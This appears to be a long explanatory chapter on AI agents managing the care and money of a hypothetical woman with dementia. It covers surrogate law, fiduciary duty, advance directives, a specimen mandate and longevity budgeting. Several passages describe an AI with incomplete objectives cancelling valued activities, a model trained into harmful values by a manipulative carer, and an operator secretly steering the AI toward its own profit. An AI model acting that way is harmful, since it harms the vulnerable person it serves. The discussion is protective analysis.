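Relatives might suspect that the operator profits if a patient dies sooner, or if the patient lives longer. They could question a human agent, who could admit to doubts or change their mind. A chatbot can also answer questions and revise its answers, but a family that no longer trusts the operator has little reason to believe the original answer or the revised one. Ruth has no relatives, but an old friend could still end up in court over the decision.

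A doctor who stops treatment has normally talked first to another person who shares responsibility. With a roboagent, the doctor might have to end Ruth's life support on a program's instruction while privately thinking it was a mistake. If the doctor could always refuse, the roboagent would no longer make the final decision, and patients would again depend on a stranger's judgment.

#### The reply from human failings

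Defenders of AI surrogates can answer that the present system is poor. Human surrogates are wrong about a third of the time in the hypothetical tests. Making the decisions can also distress them. *The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies with data on 2,854 surrogates and found that it had a negative emotional effect on at least a third of them, such as stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had decided correctly. These effects often lasted months and sometimes years.

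This is a strong argument for giving surrogates better help. A prediction that agrees with a daughter's own view could relieve some of her guilt, although one that disagrees could add to it. The argument for replacing surrogates is weaker, because they must do more than predict accurately. They also have to argue with a hospital, notice that the patient is in pain, and answer to a court. In Utah, a court can stop an agent who is unwilling or unable to carry out these duties. To stop a roboagent, it would have to find and instruct whoever controlled the software.

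The case for AI is strongest for patients who have no surrogate, because the AI would not be replacing anyone. Medical Futility Blog proposes using AI to guide decisions for these unrepresented patients, and to help surrogates who are unsure and families who disagree. It leaves open whether the AI should only guide the decision-maker, set a default choice, or make the decision itself.

Utah's procedure for such patients is an alternative to letting an AI decide. If a careful search finds no agent, guardian or default surrogate, the professional in charge of the patient's care can designate another physician to decide, with the agreement of an ethics committee. That physician cannot be treating the patient or working under the professional who designated them, and must follow the patient's wishes if they can reasonably find them out. An AI that holds Ruth's past statements could give this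 physician the information they lack. If the AI decided alone, Ruth would have no friend or relative to notice if it had misunderstood her.

### Who could make each care decision

AI agents already schedule appointments, triage patients, handle clinical documentation, and support diagnosis and medical decisions, according to *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026). An agent needs little more than permission to book a visit to Ruth's usual doctor, but choosing a new doctor for her is a health-care decision.

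The table assumes that Ruth lacks capacity to make the decision in question. The American column follows the 2023 model Act for medical matters, but state laws differ. In the English column, an attorney is someone Ruth appointed and a deputy is someone the court appointed.

| Decision | United States | England and Wales | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a visit to her usual doctor | Anyone acting with her surrogate's permission | Anyone acting for her attorney, deputy or carers | Book the visit and arrange transport |
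| Pay the home-care agency | Trustee, trust director or financial agent, any of which can be a company | Trustee, property attorney or property deputy, including a trust corporation | Pay within limits that a human or company with authority has set |
| Choose a new home-care agency | Health-care agent or another surrogate | Welfare attorney or deputy; otherwise those arranging her care, in her best interests | Compare agencies, prices and inspection reports |
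| Find that she lacks capacity | A physician, psychologist or other listed professional, or a court | The person who needs to act must reasonably believe it; the court decides disputes | Report changes in her speech or behaviour |
| Consent to antibiotics | Health-care agent or another surrogate | Welfare attorney or deputy; otherwise the treating doctor, in her best interests | Check her allergies and past reactions |
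| Move her to a nursing home for more than 100 days | Health-care agent, usually with specific written permission | Welfare attorney or deputy, or the court; depriving her of liberty needs separate authority | Estimate costs and collect evidence of her preferences |
| Refuse a ventilator during pneumonia | Health-care agent or another surrogate, following her wishes if known | Ruth herself, through a valid advance refusal; an attorney with express power; otherwise doctors or the court, but never a deputy | Find her past statements and offer a prediction |
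| Withdraw a ventilator she has long used because of a disability | Health-care agent or default surrogate, only if she authorised it, does not need it, or has declined severely without showing that she wants it | As for refusing a ventilator | Find her past statements, including any that support continuing |

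## Turning a person's wishes into instructions

The AI will help whoever holds legal authority over Ruth's money and care. It will work from her mandate, which may have to last fifteen years.

### Why no mandate can cover every case

Suppose a decision could depend on twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ruth is in pain, short of cash or alone in the house. The answers can combine in more than a million ways, and Ruth could write instructions for a few hundred at most.

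In economics and law, an incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some situations open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing such contracts with telling an AI what to do. In reinforcement learning, developers give the AI a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the AI learns to act in ways that score well. Problems arise where the scores differ from what people value. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can write a complete contract for an AI because real situations are too varied to list and human values are hard to turn into scores.

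Leaving a wish out of the instructions can do a lot of damage. Suppose Ruth's AI scores well when her savings last and she doesn't fall, but its instructions don't mention her trips to church. Each trip costs money and carries a small risk of a fall, so the AI would cancel them all. A more capable AI would only do this more thoroughly. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) cites a mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that an AI with an incomplete objective can do harm with no upper limit.

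People manage with incomplete instructions because they share a background of law and custom. If Ruth asks a cleaner to clear her desk, the cleaner knows not to throw out her old letters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use the same background to fill gaps in its instructions. Current language models have learned much of this background from text and would probably keep the letters too. But they can't learn from general text which of her neighbours Ruth trusts.

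### Three ways to fill the gaps

Tom, a neighbour, drives Ruth to church every Sunday and has never taken money for it. His car breaks down, and he asks the AI whether Ruth would pay $2,500 for the repair. Her mandate doesn't mention him.

#### Fixed rules

If the mandate bans gifts above $100, the AI refuses to make them. Anyone can check whether it obeyed such a rule, and testers can try the rule out before Ruth depends on it. She can also work out the most a swindler could get by persuading the AI to make gifts. If the mandate also limits total gifts to $600 a year, and something outside the AI enforces that limit, the swindler gets at most $600 a year.

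The same rule could leave Ruth without her lift to church. Weekly taxis at $50 for each return trip would cost $2,600 a year, more than the repair. Rules also become outdated, since $100 will buy less in ten years.

#### A general standard

The law usually deals with gaps by requiring a fiduciary to be loyal and careful. Benthall and Shekman describe an economic account in which a court can then fill in the terms the parties would have agreed on if they could have negotiated everything.

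Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers have so much discretion over their users' interests that only open-ended duties can cover it. He places these duties on the developer, or whoever else controls the system, because they can change it at any time. They can breach the duties without harming anyone. For example, Ruth's operator would be disloyal if it secretly changed the AI to favour its own payment service, even if she paid no more.

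A standard makes the AI's answer to Tom hard to predict. The AI could pay because the lifts are good for Ruth, or refuse because a neighbour's request for money can be the start of exploitation. Even "loyalty" has two legal meanings. A fiduciary follows the person's directions under the obedience model, but uses more discretion to serve the person's interests under the best-interests model. If Ruth has become confused and tells the AI to pay, an obedient AI pays, while a best-interests AI first considers whether the payment is good for her.

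In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes a fiduciary standard for conversational agents in general. Their makers design them to feel like human advisers, and users tell them about their health and money without knowing who else has paid to influence the answers. Erickson would require an agent to put the user's interests above prolonging the conversation, disclose conflicts of interest, and protect private information. Erickson acknowledges that these agents have no such duty now, so Ruth would need a trust document or contract that imposes it on her operator.

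Erickson answers three objections:

- **A tool can't owe loyalty.** Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent.
- **The duty is impractical.** Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices already work under similar duties. The comparison is imperfect, because one software update can change how an operator treats thousands of clients overnight.
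- **A protective agent would override its users.** Erickson thinks it should usually warn people and still help them, depending on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it affects others.

If Ruth wanted a whisky every evening, the agent could order it and warn her about falls. But she might forget the warning before she poured the drink, so a warning protects her less than it protects most adults.

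#### A model of Ruth's values

The AI could also ask what Ruth herself would do. Like the settlor-trained trustee and the medical preference predictor, the system that Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes would learn from one person's records, but it would also keep learning as it worked:

1. A language model trained on those records acts for the person and asks them when it is unsure. Several versions of the model can run side by side, and disagreement between them is a sign of uncertainty.
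2. The model trains on each answer, so that it need not ask the same thing again.
3. The questions become rarer, until the person answers only a few hard ones a day.

Branwen argues that well-chosen questions reveal more than passive records, because daily life is repetitive. Ruth can use this idea with any system she buys. An hour spent answering questions about cases like Tom's would teach an AI more about her than ten years of supermarket receipts.

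The proposal is also meant to protect people from fraud. Branwen describes a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to handle phone calls and had her daughter screen them. Ruth has no daughter, so screening calls and messages may be the most useful thing such a model could do for her.

No one has shown that the full system works. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype trained on his own writing. He has founded a company to develop the idea, so he has an interest in its success. He suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, which would add more than $12,000 a year to Ruth's $70,000 of living and care costs.

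The main difficulty for Ruth is that the system needs someone who can answer its questions and correct its mistakes. She can do both at 78, but at 86 she might give two different answers to the same question in one afternoon, or agree with whatever the AI suggests. If the model kept training on her answers, it would gradually learn the effects of her illness as if they were her values. A dishonest carer could also spend months training it to treat gifts to carers as something Ruth wants. Benthall and Shekman advise against training a system on a person's interests while it is in use, because people can manipulate the training.

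But if the training stopped, the model would not reflect real changes, such as a new friendship or a growing dislike of crowds. The safest compromise is to stop training it before Ruth's judgment becomes unreliable, and to keep her later statements in a dated log for humans to read. Her trustee could then learn from the model that she once paid for another neighbour's boiler, and the trustee would decide about Tom.

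Ruth needs all three methods. Fixed rules suit large or irreversible decisions, where a mistake would do the most harm. A model of her values suits matters of taste, such as which concert to book. The operator's fiduciary duty should cover everything the AI does, including in cases nobody foresaw.

### Designing the AI around Ruth's interests

Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary duty into a series of questions for people who design or audit an AI. They warn that working through these questions can be necessary for legal compliance but is never enough.

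#### Context and the people served

The designer first decides what the AI is for, because nobody is a fiduciary for every purpose. Paying Ruth's bills and coordinating her care are separate jobs with different rules about sharing information. The care agency needs to know that she falls at night, but a company selling her insurance does not.

The next step is to identify the principals, the people whose interests the AI must serve. Ruth is one. The trustee may use the system every day, and the operator runs it, but neither is a principal. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical AI that serves its patients' best interests but obeys the staff who operate it. In Ruth's case, that obedience needs limits, because a trustee should not be able to order the AI to hide a payment from her.

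Ruth's trust may also have another beneficiary, such as an animal shelter that inherits whatever is left when she dies. Every dollar she spends on care then reduces the shelter's share. Benthall and Shekman call combining such interests "aggregation". Trust law often requires a trustee to treat beneficiaries impartially, which leaves the trustee to decide how to balance their interests. Ruth can avoid the problem by stating in the trust document that her own needs come first.

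#### Assessing her interests

The designer can learn about Ruth's interests from what she does, what she says she prefers, and measurements of how she feels, but all of these can mislead. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If she never takes taxis, she may be saving money or she may enjoy walking. Her stated preferences may depend on whether she is asked about keeping her home or avoiding a fall. Her mood could be low because she slept badly.

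There is also the question of how much the future should count. A standard formula in reinforcement learning gives the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate benefit, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the situation that follows. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much later benefits count. If each step is a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 60 percent of the same benefit today when β is 0.95, and about 11 percent when β is 0.80.

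Ruth saved hard in her forties, so a model trained on her bank records might infer that β is close to 1. Unless the model also allowed for her life expectancy, it would still be saving her money when she was 84, for years she was unlikely to see. Benthall and Shekman discuss advisers who correct clients for being too impatient, but an AI acting for Ruth might need to correct the opposite tendency.

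#### Building in loyalty

Benthall and Shekman divide loyalty into a general rule against designs that conflict with the person's best interests and narrower rules on matters such as confidentiality and disclosure. Ruth's operator should take no commission from care agencies and should use her conversations only to help her.

A percentage fee would still give the operator a reason to keep her spending low. Lange draws on a legal approach under which a fiduciary eliminates a conflict of interest, neutralises it, or stops the activity that causes it. The simplest option is for the operator to charge a flat fee. It could also let an independent trustee decide on large payments, or give up any role in her spending.

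#### Building in care

An AI caring for Ruth needs to know how much of its answer comes from evidence about her and how much from general assumptions. Suppose a model assumes a 70 percent chance that a woman like her would prefer a lively nursing home to a quiet one. If her records are only 1.1 times as likely to come from someone who prefers a lively home as from someone who prefers a quiet one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.1, which raises the chance to just 72 percent. That answer would sound like a judgment about Ruth, but nearly all of it would come from the starting assumption.

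If she had written letters complaining about noise for ten years, those letters might be ten times as likely to come from someone who prefers quiet as from someone who prefers a lively home. The chance that she would prefer the lively home would then fall to 19 percent. Her trustee should ask the operator to report both the starting assumption and the final estimate.

The operator could also have a second model check the first. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose a "guardian model" for AI connected to the brain, and a similar model could check Ruth's payments.

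### When Ruth refused treatment but now seems content

At 78, Ruth writes that if she has dementia and no longer recognises her friends, she refuses all treatment that would prolong her life. At 86 she recognises nobody. She hums along to the radio, enjoys her meals and likes sitting in the garden. She then develops mild pneumonia, which a week of antibiotic tablets would probably cure.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered the real case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day and read the pages of her mystery novel in no apparent order. Andrew Firlik, who met her as a medical student, thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment. *Personhood, Critical Interests,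 and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* tests his answer using the example of oral antibiotics for pneumonia, a treatment that would hardly bother her.

#### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) begins with the reasons for respecting anyone's choices. One possible reason is that people usually know what is best for them. If that were the only reason, Ruth's refusal would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in conditions they have never experienced.

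Dworkin rejects this reason as incomplete, since competent people are also allowed to make choices they know are bad for them. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Ruth may care how her life ends just as she cared how she lived it. On this view, she keeps a right to have her earlier decision respected unless she changed her mind while still competent. Dworkin calls this right "precedent autonomy".

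Dworkin supports this view with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. If the man changes his mind while competent, doctors should give him the blood. Suppose instead that an accident temporarily deranges him and he asks for blood, but he would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had received it. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy, even though he wants it at the time.

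Dworkin's later book *Life's Dominion* adds a distinction between two kinds of interests. Ruth's pleasure in the garden is an experiential interest, something good because she enjoys it. Her views about what makes her life as a whole go well are critical interests. Dworkin thinks that people with advanced dementia can no longer form such views, but that the ones they formed earlier still count. Letting Ruth die could therefore be in her best interests even though she is happy.

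He accepts that his position has "austere consequences". He thinks Ruth's doctors would have to withhold treatment to respect her autonomy, even if she begged for it. He allows that they might be unable to bring themselves to withhold it, or might have other good reasons to treat her, but he holds that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

#### Dresser's case for the present person

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, objects to giving the directive this much power. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) relies partly on research showing that people overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Many adapt and have a better life than healthy people expect.

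Dresser also argues that a patient's concerns can change. Ruth may no longer remember why she wrote the refusal, and her behaviour now expresses different preferences. Dresser would have families and doctors examine how each option would affect Ruth now, and reject those that would cause her pain or distress. Directives would have less power under this approach but would still have some value.

#### What the disagreement depends on

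Dresser's evidence about adaptation is strong if Ruth refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. Ruth was wrong about that, so her reason no longer applies. The evidence is much weaker if she wrote, "I don't want my life to end this way, however happy I seem." Dworkin accepts that people predict their future well-being badly, and his argument doesn't depend on accurate predictions. Ruth should therefore write down her reason as well as her refusal.

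Even a clear reason does not answer Dresser's other objection, which is that the woman who would die is the one enjoying the garden, and the reason now means nothing to her. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, argues that philosophers like Dworkin undervalue such contentment. Byers also describes Jennifer Hawkins's principle that something can be good for a person only if it improves her present experience or she values it at the time. Dworkin would reply that this principle rules out his critical interests from the start.

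Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether people like Margo have only experiential interests. As Carter explains, Jaworska thinks people with dementia can still value things, not just want them. People value something when they think they are right to care about it, their self-worth depends on it, and it matters to them apart from how it makes them feel. If Ruth insists on feeding a neighbour's cat and is ashamed when she forgets, she probably values the cat's welfare, whereas wanting a second slice of cake is only a desire. Carter goes further, arguing that a patient's present settled dispositions can overrule a directive, at least when the life-saving treatment is painless.

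The table applies Dworkin's and Dresser's arguments, which they did not design for AI, to an AI that advises Ruth's health-care agent. The agent makes the decision.

| Situation | Advice on Dworkin's view | Advice on Dresser's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is content, and tablets would probably cure her | Follow the refusal and keep her comfortable | Give the tablets |
| She asks for the tablets | Still follow the refusal, while telling the agent that she asked | Give the tablets |
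| Treatment would require sedation and physical restraint | Follow the refusal | Probably refuse, because the treatment would distress her |
| She left no refusal, but a model predicts that she would have refused | Use the prediction only as evidence about her best interests | Give more weight to her present condition |

The last row limits what any personal model can do, even on Dworkin's view. Dworkin requires that the patient actually made a past decision with her present circumstances in mind. A guess based on her character doesn't count as her decision, however accurate it is.

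Under the American model Act, Ruth's agent must normally follow a clear instruction, so the wording she chooses at 78 could decide whether she gets the tablets. She should also mention food and drink separately, because a refusal of "all life-prolonging treatment" leaves it unclear whether they are included. Byers describes Norman Cantor's proposal to let directives stop food and drink at a chosen stage of dementia, while Wayne Shelton and his co-authors argue that directives should apply less to feeding than people often assume.

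### A specimen mandate for Ruth

In this sample mandate, Ruth is 78, lives at home, and has chosen a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. Her health-care directive should repeat the wording of clause 4, because if the two differed, the later one could revoke the earlier one. Her lawyer would need to adapt the mandate to state law.

> **Instructions for the AI that helps manage my affairs**
>
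> You work under the authority of my trustee and my health-care agent and have none of your own. If these instructions conflict with my trust or my health-care directive, follow those documents.
>
> **1. My aims, most important first**
>
> 1. Keep me free from pain, fear and neglect.
> 2. Keep me at home as long as my health-care agent thinks it is safe enough. I accept some risk of falling.
> 3. Keep up what I enjoy, especially church, music, the garden and my friends.
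> 4. Make my money last for my lifetime.
> 5. Leave the rest to the animal shelter.
>
> Ask before you accept a large loss to a lower aim for a small gain to a higher one.
>
> **2. Decisions for humans**
>
> My health-care agent decides on treatment, food and drink, where I live, and who cares for me. My trustee decides on investments, loans, lawsuits, selling my home, and any contract longer than three months. You may recommend, but wait for a written yes.
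>
> **3. Spending limits**
>
> Pay bills of up to $3,500 each to suppliers my trustee has approved. Spend no more than $6,500 a month or $75,000 a year in total. Within those totals, gifts may not exceed $100 each or $600 a year. Ask my trustee about anything else. Only my trustee may change these limits, and must review them every January.
>
> **4. If I have dementia and no longer recognise my friends**
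>
> I refuse ventilators, resuscitation, and hospital treatment meant to prolong my life, because I fear distress and restraint. I accept antibiotic tablets at home if I usually seem content. Always offer me food and drink, but never force them on me, for the same reason. Show my agent this clause and the record of my recent moods.
>
> **5. Changed wishes**
>
> While I can make a decision myself, follow my latest choice within these limits. After that, report a changed wish if I express it without prompting on three days within two weeks, and someone who would gain nothing from it has also seen or heard it. My agent or trustee decides what to do. Report distress or resistance to care immediately. A changed wish can never increase your powers.
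>
> **6. When you are unsure**
>
> You are unsure if no instruction fits, my aims conflict, the records disagree, or your answer changes when you reword the question. Continue my existing care and make no new commitment. Send the right person the choices, costs and deadline. If they don't reply in time, contact their substitute, and never treat silence as a yes. In an emergency, call 911 first.

The annual limit is $5,000 above Ruth's expected costs, which leaves room for small unexpected expenses. Without the last sentence of clause 1, the AI could apply the ranking strictly and recommend spending most of her savings on a tiny improvement in her comfort, because comfort ranks above making the money last.

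Tom's request for $2,500 exceeds the gift limit, so the AI sends it to the trustee, along with the cost of a year of taxis and anything Ruth has said about him. If Ruth's heating fails in January, the AI can pay an approved firm $1,800 to repair it that day. If the trustee hasn't approved a heating firm, Ruth could be left in a cold house under clause 6 while the AI waits for an answer. The trustee should therefore approve at least two firms for each essential service before the AI starts work.

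Someone who agreed with Dworkin would change clause 4 to refuse the tablets as well, "even if I seem happy or ask for them". They would also need a health-care agent willing to carry that out.

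## Making the money last until death

In her mandate, Ruth asks the AI to make her money last for her lifetime, but nobody knows how long that will be. If the AI spends too fast, she could run out of money in her nineties, when she can do nothing about it. Insurers call this danger longevity risk. But if the AI spends too slowly, she could die at 84 with most of her savings untouched, after going without a night carer she could easily have afforded.

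### The expected cost of lifelong care

To budget for Ruth, the AI needs an estimate that allows for all the lifespans she might have. For each future year, it multiplies that year's net cost by the chance that she will be alive to need it. It then discounts the result, because money she needs later can earn a return in the meantime, and adds up the years:

C = Σ p(t) × c(t) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

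- C is the expected cost in today's money.
- t counts the years from now, and T is the last year in which she could plausibly still be alive.
- p(t) is the chance that she is alive at the end of year t.
- c(t) is her net cost in year t at today's prices, meaning her living and care costs minus her pension.
- r is the yearly return on her savings after inflation, here 2 percent.

The chances come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023. It shows 69,387 women alive at 78 and 52,857 at 84, so Ruth's chance of reaching 84 is 52,857 / 69,387, or 76 percent. The average woman of 78 lives another eleven years.

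Suppose Ruth spends six years at home, drawing $40,000 a year from her savings, and then moves to a nursing home and draws $100,000 a year. Year 1 adds 0.967 × $40,000 / 1.02, or about $37,900. Year 14 adds about $24,800, because she has a one-in-three chance of living to need the $100,000. The total is about $622,000, which is roughly $35,000 too low because the calculation treats each year's costs as a single payment at the end of the year and so leaves out the last months of her life.

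Ruth could run out of money even if an operator truthfully told her that her $900,000 was well above the expected cost. After six years at home she would have $761,000 left, and eight years in a nursing home would reduce that to $34,000 by her 92nd birthday, which would not cover the next year's bill. The expected cost is low because many women die before they need much nursing care, but Ruth can't spend the money those women didn't use.

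### When Ruth's money runs out

| Care | Age when the money runs out | Chance that she reaches that age |
|---|---|---|
| At home for life | 108 | Less than 0.1% |
| Ten years at home, then the nursing home | 95 | 18% |
| Six years at home, then the nursing home | 92 | 33% |
| Six years at home, then the better-staffed home at $170,000 a year | 90 | 44% |
| The nursing home from now on | 88 | 55% |

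These figures assume a steady 2 percent return and ignore tax. If her investments lost 20 percent in the first year, her money under the plan with six years at home would run out at about age 90 instead of 92.

The life table describes an average woman, but Ruth's early memory loss probably shortens her life, while people with $900,000 tend to live longer than people with less. The table also assumes that death rates stay at their 2023 level. The agency publishes projections too, but its life expectancies are lower than those other federal agencies use, according to Boston College researchers cited in HousingWire's *Social Security funding gap widens in 2026 trustees report*. The AI should therefore also run the budget with longer lifespans.

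#### What care costs now

Ruth's nursing home charges close to the national median price. CareScout's *Cost of Care Survey 2025* (2026) puts the median yearly cost at $129,575 for a private room, $114,975 for a semi-private room and $74,400 for assisted living. CareScout's owner, Genworth, sells long-term care insurance and so has an interest in making people worry about these costs, but the survey is large and its method is public.

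Home care costs a median of $35 an hour, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 most expensive states for long term care 2025* (2026). If $30,000 of Ruth's $70,000 goes on ordinary living costs, the other $40,000 buys about 22 hours of care a week. With about 55 hours of care a week, living at home would cost as much as the nursing home. Round-the-clock care would cost more than $300,000 a year and use up her savings in about three years. Under her mandate, staying at home comes before making the money last, so her trustee and health-care agent should agree in advance how many hours of care a week would make them reconsider.

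Location matters about as much as timing. Under the plan with six years at home, her money would last until she was 95 at CareScout's median cost for a private room in Alabama ($105,441), but only until she was 89 at the median in California ($182,135).

Prices may also rise faster than her pension and investments allow for. ThinkAdvisor reports that most kinds of care rose in price by 1 to 5 percent in the latest year. Using earlier editions of the same survey, the Jersey Vindicator calculates that the median price of a private nursing-home room rose by 48 percent between 2014 and 2025, or about 3.6 percent a year. AARP's *Long-Term Care Affordability Sharply Worsening for Middle-Income New Yorkers* reports a steeper rise for home care and assisted living, of nearly 50 percent since 2019. If Ruth's costs rose 2 percentage points a year faster than inflation, her money would run out when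 she was about 90.

### Reserves, annuities and public benefits

#### A reserve

Ruth could try to protect herself by holding back enough money for a very long life. She would need about $1.09 million today to pay for six years at home and then a nursing home until she was 95, or $1.43 million to pay for the same plan until she was 100.

An AI that had only $900,000 to manage and planned for her to reach 100 would have to limit her withdrawals to about $51,000 a year. With her pension, she would have $81,000 a year, enough for a good deal of help at home but not for the nursing home. She would live with that limit for the rest of her life to prepare for an age she has a 4 percent chance of reaching. A smaller reserve makes more sense, such as a year or two of expenses in cash, so that her trustee would not have to sell investments after a fall in the market.

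#### An annuity

An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays an income until the customer dies. The insurer uses money left by customers who die early to pay those who live long. The same formula, with c(t) set to $1, gives the fair price of $1 a year for life, which is about $9.15 for Ruth. At that price, her $900,000 would buy about $98,000 a year for life, nearly twice what she could safely draw if she had to make her own savings last until she turned 100.

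Real annuities cost more because insurers add their expenses and profit, and because people who buy annuities tend to live longer than average. An ordinary American annuity pays a fixed number of dollars, which buys less each year. If Ruth's memory loss shortens her life, a price based on healthy customers is too high for her. Some insurers offer a better price after reviewing a customer's medical records. In England, insurers sell "immediate needs annuities", which are priced this way and pay a care home directly.

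Ruth would also give up her freedom to change plans if she put everything into an annuity. She could instead insure only against a very long life. An annuity that paid $100,000 a year from her 91st birthday would have a fair price today of about $138,000. She would need another $721,000 to cover her costs until then, for a total of $859,000. The remaining $41,000 would let her pay up to about 30 percent above the fair price and still have an income for life.

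She has a 62 percent chance of dying before this annuity would pay her anything. She would also have to find an insurer willing to sell it to a 78-year-old, with payments that rise with inflation. If she can't find one, the AI should compare the fixed-dollar version with keeping the money.

#### Public benefits

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, does not typically cover long-term care (Government Accountability Office, *Older Americans*, 2010). Medicaid, the programme for people with little money, pays for nursing homes, but in many states a single person must first spend their countable savings down to about $2,000, including any money in a revocable trust. Most of Ruth's pension would then go to the home as well. Local councils in England also apply a means test.

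If Ruth's money ran out at 92, she would probably apply for Medicaid rather than lose all care. She might have to share a room, or move if her home didn't accept Medicaid. Her health-care agent should choose a home that accepts it while she can still pay privately, and the AI should start preparing the application at least a year before the money runs out. Giving away her savings to qualify sooner could delay her coverage, because states generally penalise gifts made in the five years before an application.

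Medicaid weakens the case for hoarding money. Ruth would benefit more from an extra $10,000 of care at 80 than at 93, when the money might only delay her Medicaid coverage by a month or so.

Any part of the pension that comes from Social Security could shrink. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, the programme's trustees project that its old-age fund will exhaust its reserves by 2033. Unless Congress acted, payments would then depend on incoming taxes. If Ruth received $20,000 a year from Social Security and lost a fifth of it, she would have to draw another $4,000 a year from savings, starting at about the time she might enter a nursing home.

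### How the operator's pay affects Ruth's care

The AI will make or recommend many of these choices, and the operator can influence them through the AI's settings. How Ruth pays the operator therefore matters as much as the budget.

#### A percentage of assets

An operator that charges 1 percent of assets earns about $9,000 from Ruth in the first year. If it keeps her out of the better-staffed home, the $40,000 she doesn't spend raises its fee the next year by $400. That is a small incentive for one client, but if a single change to the AI's settings had the same effect on 10,000 clients, the operator would gain $4 million a year.

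If the AI plans for Ruth to live to 100 instead of 90, the amount she can withdraw each year falls from about $85,000 to $51,000. The operator could defend this change as prudent even if it were dishonest. The trustee should therefore set the planning age, after seeing the budget at several ages.

A percentage fee also gives the operator a reason to advise against an annuity, because the operator no longer earns a fee on money paid to an insurer. Buying the annuity that starts at 91 would reduce the operator's fees by about $1,380 a year.

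#### A claim on what is left

Some operators might charge nothing during Ruth's life and take whatever remained at her death. On the plan with six years at home, the operator would get $761,000 if she died at 84, $412,000 if she died at 88, and $34,000 if she died at 92. Each extra year of her life in the nursing home would cost the operator nearly $90,000.

American states generally stop killers from inheriting from their victims, but that rule would be hard to apply to a company that stood to inherit a client's money and only recommended the cheaper care home. A company that takes all of a client's $900,000 at the start and promises lifelong care also gains if the client dies sooner, even if the contract never mentions unspent money.

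The animal shelter that inherits under Ruth's trust would also gain from her early death, and so would an insurer that had sold her an annuity. Neither of them chooses her care, and she should make sure that nobody who would profit from her early death has a say in how she is cared for.

#### Commissions

Suppose a nursing home pays the operator one month's fees, about $10,800, for each new resident. The operator gains if Ruth moves to that home, even if a better one has a vacancy. It also gains if she moves sooner than she needs to, although each year she moves early costs her an extra $60,000. Commissions on annuities would create the opposite incentive to a percentage fee. With a 5 percent commission, the operator would earn about $18,300 for selling her an annuity of $40,000 a year at the fair price.

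A manager can also steer money to its own companies. The Center for Special Needs Trust Administration, a nonprofit that managed money for people with disabilities, filed for bankruptcy in February 2024 and disclosed that more than $100 million of its clients' money was missing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Govoni et al*. In a Florida criminal case, prosecutors allege that its founder, Leo Govoni, and an accountant stole the money. Both have pleaded not guilty, and the court has tentatively set the trial for May 2027.

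The money left more than 1,500 trust funds as loans over about ten years, and court records show that it went to Govoni's own finance company, according to Disability Scoop's *FBI Arrests Man Accused Of Bilking $100 Million From Special Needs Trusts*. No AI was involved, but many of the clients, like Ruth's future self, could not have checked their own accounts. The manager's nonprofit status did not protect them. Ruth's trust should ban payments to any company connected with the operator, and an independent bank should hold the money and enforce the ban.

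#### Flat fees and pools

A flat fee removes the reward for underspending. On Ruth's plan, a 1 percent fee would total about $80,000 over fourteen years, so a flat fee of about $5,700 a year would pay the operator the same amount. If the operator insisted on $9,000 a year, Ruth would pay $126,000 and might reasonably prefer the percentage fee with a strict trustee. A flat fee also pays the operator the same whether it works hard or not, so somebody still has to check the quality of its work.

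Only a pool can reduce longevity risk; flat fees do not affect it. For one woman in Ruth's position, the cost of care typically differs from the $622,000 average by more than $400,000. If 1,000 such women shared their costs, the average cost per woman would usually be within about $27,000 of $622,000. If each contributed $650,000, they would have a good chance of paying for everyone's care for life.

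That calculation works only if each woman's lifespan and costs are independent of the others'. If a new drug kept all 1,000 women alive for two more years, or carers' wages jumped, every member would cost more at once and a larger pool would not help. Pools therefore need extra capital and regular checks by an actuary, a specialist in this kind of risk.

Ruth can combine pooling with a ban on claims to leftover money if the pool and the operator are separate. A pool must keep the money of members who die early, so the insurer or mutual fund that runs it would keep unused contributions for the surviving members. The operator would have no share in any surplus.

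| How Ruth pays | What the operator earns | What would increase its earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of assets | $9,000 in the first year, about $80,000 over fourteen years | Spending less on her; keeping her out of an annuity |
| Whatever is left at death | $761,000 if she dies at 84; $34,000 at 92 | Cheap care and an early death |
| Commission of one month's fees | $10,800 for each move | Early or repeated moves to partner homes |
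| Flat fee of $5,700 a year | About $80,000 over fourteen years | Doing less work for the same fee |

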